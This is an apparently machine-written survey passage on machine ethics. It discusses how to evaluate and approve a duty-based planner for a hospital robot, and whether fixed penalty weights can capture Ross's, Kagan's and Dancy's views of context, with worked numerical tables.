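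Neither tests nor formal proofs were common when the planner appeared. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* classified 48 systems and found that over half had only an informal evaluation, such as a few example scenarios, or none at all. The rest had tests or formal proofs, in about equal numbers. MedEthEx and GenEth were among the few that ethicists or other experts had tested. The field had no benchmarks and no agreement on which outputs were correct.

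Part of the difficulty is choosing a standard to test against. Popular opinion varies between cultures and has endorsed slavery. Ethicists disagree, and the law doesn't cover most everyday lies. A proof avoids these problems only by assuming that the specification is already right.

A search found no tests or deployments of the duties planner from 2025 or 2026. Much recent work on evaluation is about language models, but some of its criticisms apply here. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) cites a survey of 69 papers on evaluating the ethics of language models. Most of those papers used prepared scenarios that pointed out the morally relevant facts. Such tests can't show whether a system would notice those facts itself. The simulated car has the same advantage because its model specifies whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy, which a real car would have to work out from its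 cameras.

*Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning in AI, finds that tests of a model's justifications usually don't check whether the reasoning supports the decision. This is easier to check in the planner because its penalties and constraint determine its choice, and anyone with access to the planner's model can recalculate that choice. *ABHBench* (2026) argues that most evaluations rely on text scenarios and neglect how a machine should act, so it tests models from an agent's point of view.

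The planner most needs a test in which duties conflict with each other, since the car could always satisfy both of its duties. The search-and-rescue simulation by Muñoz-Avila and Aha would be a good model. A user assigns the agent one victim to rescue, and on the way it may come across others it could help. This is close to Ross's case of the promise and the accident. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2024), a review of the ethics of learning with several objectives, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon found few test environments designed around ethics. One they describe, a simulated smart electricity grid, scores agents on several moral values that sometimes conflict.

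### Approving a planner

Someone who has to approve a planner for a real hospital can check how it behaves as well as its price. Most of the necessary checks use the model that the developer has already built.

The approver should begin by listing how often the robot will neglect each duty. The expected number of times for duty $\delta$ is

$$N_\delta=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,[\delta\in\Delta_{s'}]$$

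where the square bracket equals 1 if the robot neglects the duty in state $s'$ and 0 otherwise. The occupancies should be undiscounted here, so that late neglect counts in full. For the hospital robot with penalties of 4 and 2 and a tolerance of 3, the figures per 100 trips are:

| Policy | Wards disturbed | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the task within the tolerance | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest possible penalty | 0 | 100 |

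An expected penalty of 3 means little to a ward manager, but a manager can decide whether to accept 50 disturbed wards to avoid 50 late parcels. The list should also identify the disturbed wards.

The next check is to change the penalties and solve the problem again. With the tolerance still at 3, the hospital robot responds like this:

| Penalty for disturbing the ward | Penalty for breaking the promise | Probability of the ward route |
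|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | No policy passes |

Between the last two rows, the result changes suddenly from a robot that always takes the long route to no plan at all. As the penalty for breaking the promise rises from 1 to 3, the robot breaks it more often, until it does so every time. Only the ward route keeps the promise, and a higher penalty makes the long route use up more of the tolerance, leaving less for trips through the ward. A developer who raised the penalty because promises matter would get the opposite of what they intended, and would probably not find out without running the planner again.

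The tolerance needs checking too. In one version of their merging simulation, Nashed and colleagues added a risk of accidents and required that no other driver's prospects worsen by more than the tolerance. When the tolerance was below 0.50, no policy met this requirement. At 0.50 and above, the car behaved exactly as it would have with no ethical constraint, never letting anyone in. They concluded that it is still hard to predict which policy a moral principle will produce, although it is easier than when a developer edits the reward.

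The probabilities in the model may also be wrong. Suppose the model has patients in a ward asleep 30% of the time, and the penalty for sending a robot through while they sleep is 4. The expected penalty is 1.2, so a tolerance of 1.5 allows the route. But the route breaks the limit if the patients are in fact asleep more than 37.5% of the time. A nurse could probably tell the approver whether that is likely.

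The approver should then look at any state where the policy randomises, such as Gray Street in light traffic for the simulated car. Deschamps and colleagues warn that random policies can be ethically questionable where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment. If the approver would not accept the robot taking the worse of the two actions every time, they need a reason why taking it some of the time is better.

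The robot could pass all of these checks and still behave badly, so the approver should also consult ethicists who had no part in the project. The ethicists should see the facts of each case but not the penalties or the planner's choice, and some of the cases should be ones the developer didn't use to set the penalties. They should judge whole policies as well as single actions, because an ethicist might approve of one trip through the ward with urgent blood but object to a policy that wakes the patients on half of all trips, whatever the robot is carrying. Where the ethicists disagree, the approver should record the disagreement instead of averaging their judgments.

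The last step is to publish what the duties leave out. Svegliato and colleagues call this "ethical documentation", and it lets whoever deploys the system check that the conditions it depends on still hold. Nashed and colleagues compare it to the safety information that comes with consumer products. For small problems, they suggest building the fullest model possible and then solving simpler versions of it to show how much each omission changes the robot's behaviour. The hospital robot's developers might document that the model treats all wards alike, assumes that only patients mind noise, and does not record whether the parcel is urgent.

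## Whether fixed weights capture Ross's view of context

With fixed weights, the penalty for violating a duty is that duty's constant multiplied by how far the robot violates it. Ross thought that the same duty binds more strongly in some circumstances than in others, and fixed weights can represent only the simplest part of this view. Penalties that vary with the state can represent most of the rest, but someone has to choose them, and Ross saw no general rule for doing so.

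### Ross on stringency

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the second chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) wrote that each prima facie duty is "more or less incumbent on me according to the circumstances of the case". To find the duty proper, people have to study the situation until they form an opinion, and never more than an opinion, about which duty is most incumbent. He compared this to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. Nobody works out how beautiful it is overall by reasoning from its separate merits and faults.

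The course slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* (2015) quote the passage that bears most directly on weights, in which Ross wrote that he could see no general rules for estimating how stringent the duties are relative to one another. His only general remark was that "a great deal of stringency" belongs to keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning the equivalent of services received. For the rest, he quoted Aristotle's view that the decision rests with perception. Ross called this sense of one's duty in particular circumstances "highly fallible", but the only guide there is.

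Ross holds that non-maleficence is more binding than beneficence, but *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* explains why his example of killing one person to save another does not require a developer to give non-maleficence a larger weight. The killing leaves the amount of good about the same, so beneficence favours neither option, and any weight on non-maleficence, however small, is enough to forbid the killing. The size of the weight matters only when the numbers of lives are unequal. If each life counts as 100 units of good, killing one person to save five produces a surplus of 400, and non-maleficence needs a weight above 400 to forbid it.

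Ross may have meant something stronger, that some duties start with an advantage which an opposing duty has to overcome. *Are Some Prima Facie Duties More Binding than Others?* (2010) reports that McNaughton could find no reading of this claim that was both coherent and consistent with the rest of Ross's view, and it defends such a reading. It also suggests, in a note, that a promise might count as comparatively trivial when a reasonable promisee would condone breaking it for the sake of the good at stake. Whether a promise is trivial would then depend on what competes with it, so nobody could fix its weight in advance.

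Ross's view still allows duties to have definite weights. In *The Knowledge of What Is Right*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics*, he held that prima facie duties all fall on one scale of obligatoriness. He thought people know that certain kinds of act are prima facie obligatory but have only opinions about how obligatory they are. He also argued that goods must have quantities and not just an order, since people sometimes judge with confidence that one great good is worth more than two smaller ones together, and a ranking of the three goods could not tell them this. So a correct set of penalties could exist on Ross's view, though nobody could derive it from a rule or measure it exactly.

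### Why one promise binds more than another

Pickard-Cambridge raised a difficulty about promises that bears on fixed weights. Everyone thinks a promise to attend an At Home, an informal reception, binds less than a promise to come to dinner, but if the act of promising creates the obligation, all promises should bind equally.

In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, Ross wrote that people really think they have a single responsibility to their friend, which is to confer the promised benefit. He therefore rejected an easy answer that splits this responsibility into two. On that answer, the promise counts the same in both cases, but the duty to do good adds more to the obligation to attend a dinner, because an empty place inconveniences the host more.

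Ross described the strength of a promise as "a product of two factors". The first is how much the recipient values the promised service, and the second is how and when the promiser made the promise. An explicit promise, repeated and perhaps sworn, binds more than a casual one made half-attentively, and a recent promise seems to bind somewhat more than an old one. Conferring a promised benefit is $n$ times as binding as conferring the same benefit without a promise, where $n$ is always greater than 1 and much greater when the promise is very explicit. One should break the promise only to confer an unpromised benefit more than $n$ times as great.

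Ross's product gives different verdicts from the sum he rejected. Suppose that the guest's presence is worth 1 to the host of the At Home and 5 to the host of the dinner. Let the rejected account add 2 for any promise, and let Ross's $n$ be 3, so that the two accounts agree about the At Home:

| Promise | Value to the host | Value plus 2 | Value times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Home | 1 | 3 | 3 |
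| Dinner | 5 | 7 | 15 |

If the guest could do 8 units of good by sitting with a sick friend instead, breaking either promise is better under the sum, but under the product it is better to miss the At Home and still go to the dinner.

If a planner with fixed weights records only whether the robot broke a promise, it adds a constant penalty for the breach to a separate penalty, under beneficence, for the good lost. Ross's view was closer to this in 1930, when he wrote that someone who has promised a person a benefit has a general duty to do that person good and "another prima facie duty" to do what they promised.

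The developer can reproduce the product by using the value of the promised service as the measure of violation, giving fidelity a weight of $n$, and leaving the same loss out of the penalty for beneficence. But one weight covers only promises made in the same way. Since $n$ depends on how and when someone made the promise, Ross's account needs a penalty of the form

$$\phi(\text{fidelity},s)=n(s)\,b(s)$$

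where $b(s)$ is the value of the promised benefit that the robot withholds in state $s$. This is a state-dependent penalty.

Ross also distinguished circumstances that override a promise from circumstances that abolish it. A promise still binds when it has become much harder to keep, though another duty may outweigh it, but it stops binding if it becomes impossible to keep or the promisee no longer wants it kept. If a rich miser extracts a promise of £100 by pretending to be poor, Ross tentatively thought the promise would not bind, because the miser broke their implicit agreement to tell each other the truth.

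### Four ways in which circumstances matter

The statement that a duty's weight depends on the circumstances conflates four claims. To separate them, suppose the hospital has promised the laboratory a parcel by noon and the robot delivers it late. The developer has set a fixed weight of 0.1 per minute of delay, so a 20-minute delay carries a penalty of 2.

- How much is at stake can vary. A delay of 40 minutes is a larger violation than a delay of 20, so the penalty should be 4.
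- The same amount of violation can weigh more. The robot is 20 minutes late in both of two cases, but in one the promise was an offhand remark and in the other the hospital put it in writing and repeated it that morning. The penalty for breaking the written promise should perhaps be 6.
- One consideration can change the weight of another. The robot spoilt the laboratory's last parcel, and the hospital promised this one as a replacement. Breaking an unrelated offhand promise has a penalty of 2 and leaving a wrong unrepaired has a penalty of 1. Breaking a promise to repair the wrong seems worse than the two separately, so suppose that the right total is 5.
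- No rule stated in advance gives the weights. A nurse made the promise without the authority to do so, and the technician who received it has gone home. Nothing in the penalties above determines what this breach should cost.

The fixed weight gives the right answers for the two lengths of delay, but it gives 2 instead of 6 for breaking the written promise. Adding a fixed weight for reparation gives 3 instead of 5 for the replacement parcel.

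A defender of fixed weights could count 20 minutes on the written promise as 60 units of violation, which gives a penalty of 6 when multiplied by the weight of 0.1. But any penalty function can be written with fixed weights if the developer may choose the violation scores freely, because dividing each penalty by its weight gives the score needed. The claim that fixed weights are enough is therefore substantive only if the developer measures violations without first judging how bad they are, for instance in minutes. The scores in MedEthEx allowed the same adjustment.

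State-dependent penalties can give 6 for the written promise if the state records how the hospital made it. They can also give 5 for the replacement parcel if the state records both the promise and the earlier damage. The formula has a separate penalty for each duty, however, and nothing determines which duty the extra 2 units belong to:

| Where the extra 2 units go | Fidelity | Reparation | Total |
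|---|---|---|---|
| To fidelity | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| To reparation | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Half to each | 3 | 2 | 5 |

With a single tolerance for all duties, the planner behaves the same way in all three cases. If the hospital sets a separate tolerance of 3 for each duty, a robot that is certain to be late breaks the limit on fidelity in the top row but stays within both limits in the other two, so what the robot may do would depend on an arbitrary choice about how to record penalties.

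### Filling in the list

A finite model can list a penalty for every duty in every state, including the state where the nurse had no authority. But with ten yes-or-no facts and five duties, there are 1,024 combinations of facts, so the developer would need 5,120 penalties instead of five fixed weights. Nobody will consider that many one at a time, so the developer will use some rule to fill in most of them, and Ross's doubt about rules will apply again.

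Giving each situation its own penalties also makes the list hard to criticise. Pickard-Cambridge complained that nobody can show Ross to be inconsistent, because someone who picks the more stringent duty by inspection can always say that this time the other duty was more stringent. Likewise, if ethicists judge a hundred different situations and each has its own penalties, some list will fit whatever they say. By contrast, four verdicts were enough to rule out fixed weights for MedEthEx's scores.

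Ross replied that his principles do not conflict, since each describes only what tends to make an act right. Keeping a promise may be right if it does someone else a little harm but wrong if it does more. This reply suggests a weaker check that a developer could apply to the list. Other things being equal, the penalty for harm should never fall as the harm increases, and the penalty for breaking a promise should never fall as the promise becomes more explicit. Two states that differ only in something morally irrelevant, such as the colour of the corridor, should have the same penalties. A computer can test thousands of entries against such conditions, and the developer would then need to correct or explain any entry that fails.

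The entries need not be exact. Ross thought that, at most, we can say with confidence that one good is worth between, say, two and three times as much as another. If A is worth 2 to 3 units, B is worth 3 to 4 and C is worth 5 to 7, nobody can tell whether C is worth more than A and B together. C is certain to be worth more only if its range lies entirely above 7, for example if it is worth at least 8.

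The planner can use ranges too. With penalties of 4 for disturbing the ward and 2 for breaking the promise, and a tolerance of 3, the hospital robot went through the ward half the time. Suppose the developer is sure only that the broken promise deserves between 1.5 and 2.5. Planning with the higher figure keeps the robot within the limit wherever the truth lies in that range, and it lowers the probability of the ward route to one third:

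$$4p+2.5(1-p)\le3,\quad\text{so}\quad p\le\tfrac13$$

Planning with the higher penalty works for staying under a limit but not for finding the lesser wrong. If breaking the promise deserves a penalty between 3 and 5, the developer does not know whether it is worse than disturbing the ward. Using 5 would lead the planner to disturb the ward, although no one has judged that to be the lesser wrong.

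A situation outside the model is worse than an uncertain entry in it. Suppose builders close a ward and the staff move its patients' beds into the corridor. If the model has no state for patients in the corridor, the robot treats it as an ordinary corridor, with a penalty of zero, and drives through at full speed. Ross expected people to notice claims that nobody had listed. In *The Knowledge of What Is Right* he wrote that new circumstances sometimes cancel old claims and sometimes create new ones, and he admired William Wilberforce for becoming convinced that he had a new duty to end slavery and the slave trade, and for devoting his life to it. A designer can program the robot to call a person when its sensors report something unfamiliar, but the penalties and the tolerance don't produce this behavior.

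### Kagan against adding up separate weights

Shelly Kagan's article *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) criticised a common way of arguing in ethics. To find out whether a factor matters, philosophers compare two cases that differ only in that factor. If killing seems no worse than letting die in one such pair, they conclude that the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself. Kagan objected that this assumes each factor adds a fixed amount to a total, whatever the other factors are. A factor may matter in some settings and not in others. In one of his examples, killing an innocent person seems much worse than letting one die, but killing an attacker in self-defence seems just as permissible as letting the attacker die.

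With illustrative penalties, the four cases might look like this:

| Person who dies | Letting die | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent person | 4 | 10 |
| Attacker | 0 | 0 |

If killing always added the same amount, that amount would be 6, from the top row, and killing the attacker would also have to add 6. Fixed weights for separate factors cannot fit the table. A state-dependent penalty can, because the developer can enter the four numbers directly. The planner adds the penalties for different duties, but each penalty may depend on the whole state, so the sum can be any number from zero upwards.

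Kagan's objection therefore counts against fixed weights but not against the general penalty function. It still applies to how the planner combines steps. Unless the state records the first broken promise, the planner adds the penalty for a second as if the two were unrelated. The objection also applies to how developers are likely to set the penalties. A developer who finds a good penalty for noise in one ward and copies it to every other ward is making the inference that Kagan criticised.

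Defenders of adding weights can answer that Kagan described the factors too crudely. Perhaps the factor that counts against an act is that it kills someone who has done nothing to forfeit protection, rather than that it kills at all. That factor is absent when the victim is an attacker, and it could have the same weight wherever it is present. Ross dealt with awkward promises similarly, by appealing to their spirit instead of their letter. The answer may well be right, but it saves the developer no work, because only someone who already knows how the crude factors interact can write the more precise description.

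Ross did not think the value of a whole always equals the sum of the values of its parts. A vicious act is bad, and so is the pain of being punished for it, but he denied that the badness of the two together equals the sum. He thought adding was safe when the effects fell on different people, since those effects do not combine into a single whole.

### Dancy and reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy went further than Kagan in *Ethics without Principles* (2004), holding that a consideration which favours an act in one context may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from the library. If an act would give people pleasure, that is normally a reason to do it, but it may be a reason not to if they would be enjoying someone's humiliation. Dancy concluded that moral thought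 does not depend on general principles, a view called *moral particularism*.

A penalty of zero represents a reason that has lost its force. A reversed reason is harder to represent because penalties cannot be negative. Suppose the robot has promised to help a visitor play a cruel trick on a patient, and that having promised now counts in favour of refusing. The developer cannot enter −2 for breaking the promise, but can enter 2 for keeping it. The difference in penalty between the two acts is the same either way, so the robot ranks them in the same order.

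The totals differ. If the robot also disturbs a ward on that trip, it incurs a penalty of 4, which exceeds a tolerance of 3, so the plan fails. A credit of 2 for breaking the promise would reduce the total to 2, and the plan would pass. Here the restriction looks like an advantage, since breaking wicked promises should not make it permissible for a robot to disturb a ward.

Ross's defenders can deny that a basic duty ever counts for an act in one case and against it in another. Ross compared the prima facie rightness of keeping a promise to the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, which the triangle has whatever its size. On this view, the stolen book is weak evidence against Ross, because the underlying duty was always to return things to whoever is entitled to them. Dancy distinguished between a reason and the conditions that allow it to be one. He would say that the lender not having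 stolen the book is such a condition, not part of the reason for returning it. If so, "entitled" is only shorthand for a list of conditions that may have no end.

The dispute over where a reason stops and its conditions begin does not affect the planner's behaviour, because the penalty for a state is the same on both views. But if the list of conditions is endless, every finite model omits some. Ross's defender cannot rule out an endless list for the narrower duties that developers use, such as operating quietly.

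### Whether Ross was a particularist

Many readers have taken Ross to be a particularist about the duty proper, though not about prima facie duties, because he denied that there are general rules for how stringent a duty is. Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, argued that Ross was no more a particularist than a utilitarian or a Kantian is. On Olsen's reading, Ross's criterion is completely general, since an act is right exactly when no alternative has a better balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness.

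Utilitarianism has a criterion of the same form, and it does not list how much good each act does. Ross made a similar comparison. He observed that people who agree that virtue, intelligent thought and pleasure are all good still disagree about how much each is worth, and that this casts no doubt on whether these things are good.

A particularist can reply that the criterion is too general to divide the two sides. Nearly everyone can accept that the right act is the one with the best balance of reasons, even people who think the reasons follow no pattern. By contrast, a utilitarian who values only pleasure names something one might measure before deciding what is right. The planner supports this reply, because an instruction to minimise the total penalty takes one line of code and is as general as Olsen's criterion, but gives no guidance until someone has filled in $\phi$.

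Philosophers also disagree about whether Ross meant to offer a criterion at all. In *Rossian Minimalism*, Markosian writes that Ross may have intended a unified theory of what makes any act right, or may have been a pluralist who thought that right acts share no interesting feature except being right. Markosian goes on to defend a theory on which an act is right if it minimises total prima facie wrongness. Olsen prefers Ross's balance, which also counts prima facie rightness. Markosian's theory is much closer to the planner, whose penalties measure only wrongness. But the planner follows even that theory only when its tolerance leaves no room for neglecting duties to save time.

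### Default weights that context can change

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) offer an approach between five constants and 5,120 separate entries. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, they gave each reason a default weight that other facts can modify. An *undercutter* cancels the weight, an *attenuator* reduces it and an *amplifier* increases it. These modifying facts are not themselves reasons for or against anything.

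In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece would like it, but she stole a toy from another child earlier. Then your mother sees how hungry the niece looks and releases you from the promise, and you learn that the niece sincerely regrets the theft.

| Consideration | Bears on | Default weight | Weight after the release and the regret |
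|---|---|---|---|
| Your promise | Eating the cake | 2 | 0 |
| Your pleasure | Eating the cake | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece's hunger | Giving it away | 3 | 3 |
| Your niece's pleasure | Giving it away | 2 | 2 |
| The stolen toy | Giving it away | −3 | −1 |

At the default weights, eating the cake wins 4 to 2. After the changes, giving it away wins 4 to 2, although there is no new reason for either option.

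With five duties and ten facts, a developer would need five default weights and at most 50 numbers for how each fact modifies each duty. Alcaraz and colleagues also allow modifiers to act on other modifiers. This requires more numbers but can represent facts that matter only in combination.

They estimate the weights from cases with known answers. A genetic algorithm starts with ten sets of weights, keeps those that get the most cases right, mixes them and makes random changes, and repeats this for 100 rounds. They tested it on randomly generated cases, each with five options. The algorithm learned from 200 cases and then had to identify the permissible options in 300 others.

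With 50 considerations, it was right about 90% of the time, and with 100, more than 80% of the time. When the researchers gave each training case a 40% chance of having its answer replaced by a random one, accuracy with 50 considerations stayed above 90%. They also tried four formulas for combining modifiers with default weights, including one that adds and one that multiplies. Learning with one formula from data produced by another made little difference, and accuracy was between 90.3% and 95.7% for every pairing.

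In the last experiment the algorithm learned nothing, and every consideration had a weight of 2.5. This gave the right answer 62% of the time with the adding formula and 69% to 73% of the time with the other formulas. Much of the success therefore came from knowing which considerations bear on which options, and in a real application experts would have to supply that knowledge.

All the cases came from the researchers' own model, so the experiments show that the algorithm can recover verdicts that have this structure. The researchers left for later the question of whether ethicists' verdicts have it. The experiment with the four formulas also gives a reason for caution about using the learned weights as penalties. If the wrong formula predicts verdicts about as well as the right one, good predictions do not show that the weights are correct. The planner needs correct weights because it multiplies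 them by probabilities and adds them up over a whole trip.

Alcaraz and colleagues remark that one can plausibly restate Ross's theory without any modifiers. This seems right for releases from promises. Ross described the duty as one of not letting down somebody who trusts you to do what they want done. Once they stop wanting it, that reason no longer exists, so no modifier is needed to cancel it. His factor $n$ is harder to restate, because by 1939 Ross was treating the explicitness of a promise much as an amplifier. In the multiplicative formula, an amplifier of 2 turns a weight of 5 into $5\times(1+2)=15$, just as an $n$ of 3 did for the promise to come to dinner.

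### Agents that learn an order of reasons

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, avoid weights. They object that moral rewards only make sense if the moral quality of an action can be expressed as a number. Their agent delivers parcels across a narrow bridge, where people may be standing in its way or drowning in the water below. Its rules link facts to obligations, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, wait", and some rules take priority over others. A filter removes every action that conflicts with the resulting obligations, and the agent does its task with the remaining actions. If two obligations conflict and neither has priority, the agent picks one at random.

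The agent learns the rules and their order from a *moral judge*, who may be a person or another program. When the agent does something wrong, the judge tells it what it should have done and for what reason. An agent that ignores a drowning person because it has no rule about drowning learns one from this correction. This partly addresses Ross's point about new claims, since the list of reasons can grow after the designers have finished. But the agent must be able to detect the relevant fact, and somebody must notice the mistake.

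Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In simulations of the bridge, the agent learned its rules from feedback and acted on them. Dargasz also compared it with an agent trained on separate moral and practical rewards, and discussed a possible weakness of the approach, which is that it neglects consequences and their probabilities.

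A fixed order of reasons can do worse than fixed weights when the amount at stake varies. Suppose the judge says that the agent should break a trivial promise to help accident victims, but should keep a solemn promise instead of doing a stranger a small favour. If the agent has one rule for promises and one for helping, the first verdict requires ranking helping above promises and the second requires the reverse, so no order fits both. Fixed weights can fit both. Suppose the trivial promise scores 1, the solemn promise 5, the accident 10 and the favour 1, and promises have a weight of 2 and helping a weight of 1. The accident then outweighs the trivial promise by 10 to 2, and the solemn promise outweighs the favour by 10 to 1. With a fixed order, the agent can reach these verdicts only by learning separate rules for solemn and trivial promises, or for great and small needs.

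In one of Dargasz's examples, an agent that ranks rescuing people above not pushing them will push someone off a bridge to reach a person who is drowning. Dargasz regards this as arguably sound reasoning, but Ross's remark about killing one person to keep another alive suggests the opposite. The answer depends largely on whether the agent could then save both people before either drowned, and an order of priority that ignores probabilities cannot reflect how likely that is.
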